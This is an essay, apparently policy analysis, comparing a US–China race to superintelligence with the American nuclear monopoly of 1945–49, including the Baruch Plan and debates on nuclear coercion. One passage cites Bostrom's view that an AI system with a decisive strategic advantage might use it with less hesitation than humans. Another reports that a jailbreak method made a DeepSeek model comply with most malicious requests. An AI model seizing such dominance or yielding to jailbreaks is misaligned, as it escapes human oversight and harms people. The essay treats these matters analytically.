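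Chinese researchers also tend to picture a different route to human-level AI. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy and whose work Thompson quotes, finds that they expect it to emerge gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world. She suspects that each country's vision reflects what it already has, since China has a strong robotics industry but few advanced chips, while the United States has many advanced chips but a weak robotics industry.

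China's intentions are hard to infer from its behaviour. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. A Chinese government that wanted superintelligence but lacked chips might do much of what Beijing is doing now: spread existing models through the economy, build up domestic chipmaking and wait. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI development to both industry constraints and official policy. How much each contributes matters a great deal, because the constraints could ease.

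### Is the race an American story?

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that had marked the nuclear arms race, and they found little in China's public statements or actions to suggest that it was trying to get there first. They added that US policy had been inconsistent, since Washington had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China.

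Rendall and colleagues draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which argues that the story of China racing for superintelligence, and through it for lasting dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think that some of these actors believe the story and that others may be inflating the threat. They compare the lobbying, much of which comes from technology companies, to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign dangers.

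The companies certainly have such a stake. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) documents how firms and officials use the race as an argument against regulation. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year, members of Congress who wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

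A self-serving story can still be true, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about who tells it is a good reason to want independent evidence but can't replace it. His manuscript was also circulating by May 2025, a year before Liang's remarks to investors. His claim is strongest against the full story, in which the Chinese state seeks superintelligence to dominate the world, and weaker against the more modest claim that leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI.

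### The case that China is competing, or soon would be

Chinese models are good enough to compete seriously with American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general capability in July 2026, but fell to ninth by mid-September as American companies released newer models (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)). DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also released or previewed strong models that year. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation is stronger evidence of a determined effort to keep up than of an effort to get ahead, because it depends on someone else having built the better model first. Chorzempa says the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers.

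Some official language is much more forceful than the Five-Year Plan's line on AGI. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that in September a top Chinese official described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and that Beijing wants to catch up before it worries about catastrophe. The Five-Year Plan itself promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The October guidelines warn about bubbles but also invoke a "new nationwide system" for state-led work on core technologies.

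A government with these tools might change course quickly. Trivium China points out that AI agents had been popular for only a few months when the Five-Year Plan was written, yet planners included them. The companies already have teams that know how to train frontier models, whereas in 1939 no government had a team that knew how to build a bomb. If Beijing came to believe that superintelligence was near and decisive, it could probably order a sprint within months. But it would still lack the chips it needed, so mounting a serious bid to overtake the United States would take much longer.

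Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, thinks the United States and China are already racing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he argues that Beijing has rational grounds for insecurity because the United States will probably reach AGI and superintelligence first and has made AI dominance its stated strategy. This is a good argument that China has a motive to race, but a motive is only part of what the premise requires, since Germany also had one in 1942 and did not launch a full-scale bomb program.

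"China is trying" is true in the sense that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and their government wants them to be world leaders. But as of late 2026, the Chinese state is probably not running a crash programme for superintelligence. The case for an American sprint usually depends on there being such a programme, though its advocates often cite evidence of the companies' efforts and the government's ambitions instead.

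### What outsiders can and cannot see

The Allies had to guess how far German scientists had got, but anyone can mostly find out how good Chinese AI is by testing it. Most of the leading Chinese companies publish their best models, and *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, boasts that anyone can download Kimi K3. Other models are for sale over the internet. An American laboratory can measure a new Chinese model within days of its release. Publication is also some evidence about China's aims, since a country that hoped to dominate others through a monopoly on advanced AI would have little reason to publish its best models.

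Intentions are still hard to see. Liang's remarks to investors became public only through a leak, and nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi would do if he were persuaded that superintelligence was close. Unreleased models are hidden too. Ferguson recounts that Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model to only about fifty large organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. A Chinese company could restrict a model in the same way without announcing that it existed.

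Physical evidence is also more ambiguous than it was for the bomb. An enrichment plant the size of Oak Ridge would have had one plausible purpose in 1943. A satellite can spot a large data centre, but the same building can train a frontier model or answer customers' questions, and the two uses look alike from above. So it's much easier than it was in 1942 to know what a rival has achieved, but about as hard to know what it is attempting.

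### How a sprint can create the race it fears

If China is not yet racing to build superintelligence, an American sprint could prompt it to start. Suppose Washington announces that it intends to reach superintelligence first and stay ahead. Chinese leaders who had doubted that superintelligence mattered see their main rival treat it as decisive. They can't rule out that the United States would use it against them, so they start their own programme. American officials then cite that programme as proof that they were right to hurry.

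The early stages of such a race may already be visible. In May 2026 Anthropic urged US policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" over China. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", and that letting Anthropic control AGI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, which translates the post, calls the comparison abhorrent but reports overwhelmingly supportive comments and sympathetic coverage in prominent Chinese media. Liu's blog is not state policy, but he is using the argument that launched the Manhattan Project, with an American company in place of Germany.

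The rule for when a sprint makes sense can take account of this. Let $p_0$ be the probability that China races if the United States holds back, and $p_1$ the probability that it races if the United States sprints. The other letters mean what they did for Germany, with $q$ and $r$ as the rival's chances of winning without and with an American sprint. Then sprinting is worthwhile if

$$(p_0\,q - p_1\,r)\,L > C.$$

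This example uses made-up values of $p_0 = 0.2$, $q = 0.4$, $r = 0.1$, $L = 100$ and $C = 5$. If an American sprint has no effect on China, $p_1$ is also 0.2, the left-hand side is 6 and the sprint is narrowly worthwhile. If the sprint raises the chance of a Chinese race to 60%, the left-hand side drops to 2 and the sprint is a mistake. With these numbers, the sprint stops being worthwhile once $p_1$ passes 30%.

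The rule gives a different answer once the race has begun. If China would now keep racing regardless of what the United States did, both probabilities are 0.6 and the left-hand side is 18, well above the cost. A sprint that was a mistake to start can therefore be worth continuing, and its supporters will sincerely believe that events have proved them right.

The weight this deserves depends on how much Chinese behaviour responds to American behaviour. Liang would probably keep his ambitions if America slowed down, since he has commercial and scientific reasons for them. The Chinese state's attitude seems more open to influence, and it is what would turn competition between several companies into a national sprint.

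### Signs that China had begun a sprint

Some changes would be good evidence of a Chinese sprint, though most of them could also have other causes.

| Sign of a sprint | Position in late 2026 | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies stop publishing their best models | Most still publish them | Free models earn little money |
| The state pools chips and researchers in one programme | Companies compete with each other | A chip shortage that forces rationing |
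| National plans set a target or date for AGI | The Five-Year Plan says "explore" | Official enthusiasm for a fashionable term |
| Beijing exempts AI from its limits on risky investment | The October guidelines warn against blind investment | A need to stimulate the economy |

The first two signs together would be the most worrying. American physicists' silence tipped off the Soviets during the war. If DeepSeek and Moonshot went similarly silent while the government was collecting their chips, it would be hard to find a commercial explanation. Large data centres with too few customers to justify them would add to the suspicion, as would a campaign to bring Chinese researchers home from American laboratories. There is little evidence of a mass return so far. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019,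 87 were still at one in 2025.

Agreeing on such signs in advance would help, because people who already fear a race can find support for that fear almost anywhere. Qian describes how Americans cite China's electricity supply, about twice their own, as a reason to expect China to win. But industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and the rest is of limited use for AI without advanced chips. She also asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and none of them had a clear answer.

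## What the American nuclear monopoly achieved, 1945 to 1949

During the four years of the American monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded Berlin and built its own bomb. The monopoly may have made Stalin more careful about starting a war, but it did very little to make him give anything up. This was partly because the arsenal was much smaller than almost anyone realised.

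### How much damage the arsenal could do

The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* gives the official figures, which had been secret for more than four decades.

| Year | Bombs | Total yield (kilotons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. In April 1947 it probably had enough parts for seven bombs, but none was fully assembled. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, putting one together took 39 men more than two days. Each bomb weighed about five tons, so the crew had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over it and hoist the bomb aboard. Through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one, all in a single group in New Mexico. They would have needed bases in Britain or elsewhere abroad to reach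 most Soviet targets.

The crews were also badly prepared. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, who had just taken over the bomber force, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and not one aircraft completed the mission as planned. A real attack would have been harder, because the planners knew little about where Soviet factories were.

What could 50 bombs have done in 1948, if all of them had somehow reached their targets? The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated after the war that matching the damage at Hiroshima would have taken 220 ordinary bombers carrying 2,100 tons of bombs. On that basis, 50 atomic bombs were worth roughly

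$$50 \times 2{,}100 = 105{,}000\ \text{tons}$$

of ordinary bombs. The Allies dropped about 1.35 million tons on Germany, nearly thirteen times as much, and German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the atomic bomb, because the damage would have come within days or weeks and the shock might have mattered more than the tonnage. But the Soviet Union was also a much larger country than Germany, and it had already survived the loss of its western territories in 1941.

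American officers reached a similar conclusion in a secret study in May 1949. A committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined a war plan that called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. Assuming every bomb would hit, the committee expected 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe.

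Very few Americans knew how weak the arsenal was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Secrecy probably made the United States look stronger to the Soviet Union than it was. Because of it, many of the people counting on the bomb in diplomacy also did not know how few there were.

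### Trying to use it

James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked whether he had a bomb in his pocket. Byrnes joked back that he would pull it out if Molotov did not stop stalling. Molotov conceded nothing on the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria, and the meeting ended without agreement.

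By December Byrnes had changed his approach. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that he took up a plan for international control of atomic energy after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. At the next meeting, in Moscow, he agreed to recognise the Romanian and Bulgarian governments in return for token changes. Over the following two years Communists also took full control of Poland and Hungary.

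The Soviet withdrawal from Iran in 1946 is the best candidate for a success of the American monopoly. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past their March deadline to withdraw, then left in May. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Stalin also had other reasons to leave. Iran had taken its complaint to the United Nations, and its prime minister had promised the Soviets an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament later refused to approve.

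The bomb did not prevent the Communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Four months later the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals that supplied the western half of Berlin. In July the United States sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. None had been modified to carry an atomic bomb, although newspapers treated them as atomic bombers. Stalin continued the blockade for another ten months and ended it only after an Anglo-American airlift had proved able to feed the city through the winter. But Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, which would have been easy and might have started a war.

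Historians mostly agree on these events but argue about what American leaders intended. Gar Alperovitz, in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), claimed that Truman delayed his summit with Stalin until the bomb was ready to test, and dropped it on Japan partly to make the Soviets more manageable in Europe. Many historians think Alperovitz exaggerates this motive, though Byrnes, at least, hoped the bomb would have that effect. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) describes a government that based its diplomacy, and later its war plans, on a monopoly it wrongly expected to last.

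Two other historians help explain why the bomb had so little effect. John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), emphasises Stalin's decision to show no fear. The Americans could have tested his nerve only by making a threat they were unwilling to carry out, partly for moral reasons. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on Soviet sources, David Holloway concludes that the monopoly made Stalin more cautious about using force, because he feared starting a war, but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak. Holloway's account fits Berlin particularly well, since Stalin left the aircraft alone but would not lift the blockade.

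### Did the monopoly prevent an invasion?

Winston Churchill made the largest claim for the American bomb in a speech in March 1949, when he said that without it Europe would already be Communist and London would have been under bombardment. If he was right, the monopoly achieved an enormous amount, even though it did not prevent the Communist takeover of Romania.

The Soviet Union could have invaded Western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe cite figures of 175 Soviet divisions after demobilisation, against about 375,000 Western occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 soldiers elsewhere in Western Europe. There is much less evidence that Stalin wanted to invade. The Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war, and American military planners generally thought in the late 1940s that it wanted to avoid a fight.

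Churchill's claim that the bomb saved Western Europe is hard to test, because we would see no invasion whether the bomb deterred Stalin or he never wanted to invade. Four years of peace are equally likely on both accounts, so anyone confident in the claim has to rely on other evidence about what Stalin was thinking.

In April 1950, soon after the monopoly ended, Stalin told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, that the Americans were less likely to intervene in Korea now that the Soviet Union had the bomb, and he approved the invasion of the South. The Communist victory in China had also made him bolder, so it's unclear how much the bomb contributed. But his remark suggests that the monopoly had restrained him somewhat, at least on the edges of the Soviet sphere.

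### The statistical dispute over nuclear threats

Political scientists have looked for similar effects in larger sets of cases. They distinguish deterrence from "compellence", the use of a threat to make another state change its behaviour or hand something over. Most of what the United States wanted from Stalin, such as free elections in Poland, would have required compellence.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state made a demand and threatened force if the target refused. Some threats involved several countries, which gives 242 pairs of challenger and target. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, and threats by other states about 32%. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, they add that nuclear states did no better even when they had more nuclear weapons than the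 target, which is the comparison closest to the American position before 1949.

They explain the result by what a bomb can do. A state that wants a city or a province can't use a nuclear weapon to seize it intact. It can only threaten to cause terrible suffering, and carrying out the threat would usually do it diplomatic and political harm far greater than the value of whatever is in dispute. The target knows this and doesn't believe the threat. A state defending its own survival has much more at stake, so nuclear weapons are better at deterring attacks than at extracting concessions.

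In the same issue, Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) found that nuclear superiority does help. Its data cover 20 crises from 1945 to 2001, with 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents. The state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, even after controlling for conventional forces. His later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, puts the difference at more than ten to one. Kroenig argues that a nuclear war would be worse for the weaker side, so the stronger side can tolerate a higher risk of one and its opponent backs down first.

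The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Kroenig takes his crises from a standard database, but according to *Standoffs*, about 85% of its entries contain no coercive threat. For example, the database records the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, even though neither country had threatened the other. Kroenig replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that the database is well tested and widely accepted.

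Kroenig's sample is also small. His 52 dyads represent 26 confrontations, because he counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side. *Survivability Not Superiority*, a reanalysis of his data by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, found that weapons that could survive an attack mattered more than a larger arsenal. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases, because the results change with the choice of statistical model.

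In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Dan Reiter points out a different problem with Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence, which includes only 19 overt nuclear threats. In most of the other cases, the challenger's nuclear weapons may have been irrelevant to the outcome.

The more serious difficulty is selection, which Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides of the debate neglect. An invented example shows how it could mislead. Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disputes, and its opponents quietly give in 60 times because they fear the bomb. It makes threats in the other 40, and 8 succeed (20%). A non-nuclear state also has 100 disputes, but its opponents quietly give in only 20 times. It makes threats in the other 80, and 26 succeed (32.5%). The nuclear state's threats fail more often, yet it gets its way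 68 times and the non-nuclear state only 46 times.

Sechser and Fuhrmann say that their result holds after they allow for selection, but concessions made before any threat are very hard to count. The monopoly years provide a partial check, because if Stalin had been quietly giving way out of fear of the bomb, historians should have found many issues on which he dropped a demand or accepted American terms. They have found few, apart perhaps from Iran. Kroenig's study does not directly address this period, because it covers only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. On balance, the monopoly seems to have been a weak tool for compellence, with the important qualification that the United States hardly ever tried an explicit threat.

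### Offering to give up the lead

The United States could also try to trade its lead for an agreement that nobody would have the bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power agency, published a detailed plan for such an agreement. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote it.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed that inspection alone would not work. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to catch every diversion of material to a bomb. The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread these plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end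 of the process, with no date set, and could keep making more until then.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch toughened the proposal by demanding swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium resources as a first step, before the United States had given up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process having given up little.

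Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviets' only leverage was American ignorance of their research and their uranium. Under the plan, they would have to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue.

Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that was just as one-sided. Under it, all countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, which in practice meant only the United States would disarm. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

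Moscow had several reasons to refuse the American plan. Inspectors could have given the Americans a list of targets, and Stalin did not want foreigners travelling around the country anyway. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in reality be American. After Hiroshima, Stalin had also committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the negotiations would probably have failed even with a better American plan.

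A simple model shows why the lead was so hard to trade. Let $c$ be the probability that the leading country eventually keeps its promise to disarm. Let $G$ be the other country's gain if it does, $H$ the harm if the leader learns its secrets and then walks away, and $B$ the value of refusing and building its own bomb. The country that is behind should accept only if

$$cG - (1-c)H > B.$$

With made-up values of $G = H = 10$ and $B = 4$, the rival has to be more than 70% sure that the leader will disarm. If the rival's own bomb is close to completion and $B$ rises to 8, it has to be more than 90% sure. A lead is therefore easiest to trade early, when the rival still expects to be behind for a long time, but that is also when the leader sees the least reason to offer generous terms. In 1946 this problem was worse because many American officials expected the monopoly to last for many years,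 while Stalin thought he could catch up.

### What the Baruch Plan suggests for AI agreements

Hatz describes a study for the RAND Corporation in which Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson that a proposal that locks in one country's technological advantage will not look fair to its rivals. An agreement to freeze AI development at the level of late 2026 would have this problem, because China would have to accept the large American advantage in computing power. Boudreaux and colleagues also doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement until they share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

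Zaidi and Dafoe are more hopeful about how far radical proposals can get, since Washington did officially offer to give up its monopoly. However, they argue that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies build it, it is already worth a great deal of money, and outsiders can verify less about it. They also note that more nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can retaliate, while the strategic value of better AI has no obvious plateau. Countries can more easily agree to stop when going further would gain them little.

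The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading the dangerous plants among countries, which addresses the fairness problem directly. An AI version might put jointly run data centres in both the United States and China, so that neither would be helpless if the deal broke down. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the broader idea of international control for AI. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a more modest lesson, that partial and targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The history supports this to some extent, since the measures governments eventually accepted for nuclear technology were partial.

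### Was it a decisive strategic advantage?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses the American monopoly as a rough precedent for a project that gets far ahead in AI. He thinks the United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage, or been in a position to get one, during the monopoly and for some time afterwards. He writes that it could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened or attacked any country that started a nuclear programme, as some people proposed at the time. It could instead have traded its arsenal for a strong world government with a nuclear monopoly of its own, which is roughly what the Baruch Plan would have begun.

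The United States did neither, and Bostrom uses this to argue that people with such an advantage may not use it. He reasons that leaders dislike enormous gambles, have moral scruples, are unsure of their own strength and need others' cooperation. He thinks an AI system with a decisive advantage might be much less hesitant.

"In a position to get one" is the important part of his claim. With 50 bombs, about 30 aircraft and poor maps, the United States could not have dominated the Soviet Union in 1948. It came closer to being able to do so after the monopoly ended. By 1952 it had 841 bombs, according to the Department of Energy, and the Soviet Union had perhaps 50. If the United States missed an opportunity in the 1940s, it was mainly the chance to build a much larger arsenal sooner.

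A monopoly on advanced AI could be more valuable than the nuclear monopoly was. The United States needed three years after Hiroshima to accumulate 50 bombs, but a company that has trained a new model can run thousands of copies within days if it has the chips. Advanced AI might also be a better tool for compellence. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats have failed because a bomb can destroy things but can't take them. A state whose AI could disable a rival's weapons or take over its computer networks without killing millions of people could make much more credible threats.

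## Whether it matters who leads

A country may want a lead mainly to keep someone else from having it. The American nuclear monopoly won few concessions from Stalin, but it could still have mattered a great deal if the alternative was a monopoly held by Hitler or Stalin. Two thought experiments give some idea of how much difference a German or Soviet monopoly would have made.

### Germany alone with the bomb in 1944

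If Germany had begun an all-out plutonium programme in mid-1940, finished its first bomb in January 1944 and built another every two months, it would have had six bombs by the end of 1944. It would have led the United States by about eighteen months, assuming the American programme kept to its real schedule. Popp and colleagues consider even a few German bombs by 1944 very unlikely.

Germany would have had difficulty delivering atomic bombs. The American plutonium bomb weighed nearly five tons, and a V-2 rocket could carry only about one. Germany's main heavy bomber, the Heinkel 177, could lift the weight but would have needed rebuilding to hold a bomb that wide. The plane could have reached London but not New York. Germany lost about 300 bombers in its raids on Britain in the first five months of 1944, but most aircraft survived any given night, so an atomic bomb hidden in a large raid would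 probably have got through.

Six bombs could have killed several hundred thousand people in British cities. They might also have wrecked the Normandy landings, which depended on crowded ports in southern England. But they would not have stopped the Red Army, which had about six million soldiers spread along a long front. Germany's most likely gain was a longer war, and perhaps a truce in the west, before American bombs arrived in the summer of 1945.

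Hitler would probably have used nuclear weapons. In May 1940 German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and the Dutch army surrendered that day because the Germans threatened to do the same to Utrecht. By 1944 his government had murdered millions of Jews and was firing missiles at London that could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city.

The best evidence on the other side is nerve gas. Only Germany had it, and it made about 12,000 tons of one type, tabun, but never used it in battle. One reason seems to be that Otto Ambros, a chemist who ran much of the production, told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had nerve gas too. They did not, but Germany didn't know that, and fear of retaliation restrained it. That fear would have restrained Germany less if it had had an atomic bomb, because the Allies were already burning German cities and had less left to threaten.

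### The Soviet Union alone with the bomb from 1945

If the Soviet Union had acquired bombs as fast as the United States really did, reaching 50 in 1948, and the first American test had come only in 1949, Stalin still could not have done much to America itself. The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber was not ready for service until about 1949, and even then it could not fly to most American cities and back. London and Paris would have been in range of older bombers based in Eastern Europe, though the Soviets had fewer than a hundred of these. The United States, which had the world's largest economy, would have been out of reach and working on its own bomb.

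Stalin ruled brutally at home, where his police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938 alone, but he was more careful abroad. In 1946 he pressed Turkey for bases on the Straits, then let the matter drop after the United States backed the Turks. In 1948 he settled for a treaty that limited Finland's foreign policy but left its elected government in place.

With a nuclear monopoly, Stalin would probably have pushed harder in Turkey, Iran and Berlin, and Western European governments might have hesitated to ally with Washington. Tens of millions of people could have lost some or all of their freedom. That would have been a serious loss, but Stalin could not have ruled the world with 50 bombs any more than Truman could.

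It mattered who had the bomb, and it would have mattered most if Germany had built one, because its government was losing a war and had no scruples about killing civilians.

### How much American restraint proves

The case for an American lead also depends on how the United States behaved. It dropped its first two available bombs on cities within a month of its first nuclear test. Its restraint over the next few years is weak evidence that it acted on principle, because it had few bombs.

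The Korean War is a better test. By 1952 the United States had hundreds of bombs, and neither North Korea nor China had any. Truman said publicly in November 1950 that using the bomb was under consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to object. Truman never used it. He had told advisers in 1948 that it was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women and children, so principle probably played some part. But American commanders also wanted to save bombs for a war in Europe, doubted that Korea had good targets, and worried about the Soviet response. Neither scarcity nor democracy can fully explain American restraint.

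### The argument for a democratic lead in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues most forcefully that it matters who leads, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks superintelligence will give its holder complete military dominance, and that a dictator could use it to conquer other countries and make his rule permanent. He also thinks China could develop it by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms, so he concludes that a coalition of democracies has to stay well ahead.

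Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something similar that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under what he called an "entente strategy", democracies would secure the AI supply chain, deny chips to their adversaries and build military superiority, while sharing AI's benefits with countries that joined them. If it worked, the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would permanently keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

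Their argument needs all of these to be true:

- The leader in superintelligence can dominate everyone else.
- An authoritarian leader would use this power much worse than a democratic one.
- A long lead makes the development of AI safer.
- The leader can turn its lead into an agreement that others accept.
- A democracy that gets such power remains a democracy.

Aschenbrenner's main example of dominance is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons two or three decades ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. He expects AI scientists to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines. The Gulf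 War is good evidence about battles but weaker evidence about domination, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years and had no nuclear weapons to threaten the coalition with.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

The evidence about repression within China is strong. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, points to the mass use of facial recognition and communications surveillance in Xinjiang, and argues that the need for human enforcers has always limited such systems and that AI would remove it. There is much less evidence about foreign conquest, and Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept a small arsenal. But it was far behind the superpowers, so its restraint is as hard to interpret as America's in 1946.

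An American lead would do more to prevent conquest than to prevent repression, because a government can watch its own citizens with AI that is a year or two out of date. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), concedes that even if no power could overpower the others, each could still repress its own people. He therefore wants the coalition to limit such abuses as well as defend itself, and wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Aschenbrenner would offer China a guarantee of non-interference once the United States was clearly winning. China's leaders might eventually accept second place on Aschenbrenner's terms, but accepting it on Amodei's would mean risking their own survival.

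It is also possible that neither side will lead by much. American weapons deterred the Soviet Union once it had its own, and a tyrannical government with a bomb turned out to be less dangerous than one with a monopoly might have been. Amodei doubts that AI would produce a similarly stable balance. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) he contrasted a "bipolar" world, in which China also gets millions of advanced chips, with a "unipolar" one, in which it does not. He thought that China could pull ahead from parity by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses, and that a temporary American lead might become permanent, since AI can help build better AI. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* replied that an American dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices. This is a fair objection to the framing, but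 anyone who makes it still has to explain what would stop a stronger China from pressing its advantage.

### Would the leader spend its lead well?

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, Amodei's company, both argue that a lead improves safety. Aschenbrenner writes that with a two-month lead, the United States would race ahead without pausing. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were under control. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

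A lead would make caution possible, but the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for whether the leader would be cautious. Its managers learned that Germany was years behind and did not slow down. Even with a lead over China, American companies would be only months ahead of each other and under the same commercial pressure to release models quickly. An American lead could still improve safety because Washington can regulate American companies but not Chinese ones, though much of that safety would come from the regulation.

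The nuclear precedents for turning a lead into an agreement are also weaker than they look. Aschenbrenner cites the bargain in which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology, and calls American leadership of this kind the only path "that's been shown to work". But the United States agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1968, nineteen years after the American monopoly ended. The two rivals were restricting other countries' weapons, and neither gave up its own. While the United States still had a monopoly, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

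Amodei compares sharing AI to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. That program won goodwill and helped establish international inspections, but it also spread the means to build bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. A coalition that shared powerful AI widely would face a similar problem.

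### Power inside the leading country

A nuclear monopoly was almost useless for controlling Americans. No president could have used an atomic bomb to break a strike or find out who planned to vote against him. AI could help a government do such things, and this may be the biggest weakness in using the nuclear case to argue for a democratic lead.

A leader who wants to seize power normally needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some will refuse. If machines do their jobs, he needs only the people who control the machines. Aschenbrenner describes this danger in detail for dictators, but it doesn't depend on how the leader came to power. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, argues that automating the military and the executive branch without strengthening the checks on them could end American freedom for good. He would design those checks on the assumption that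 voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

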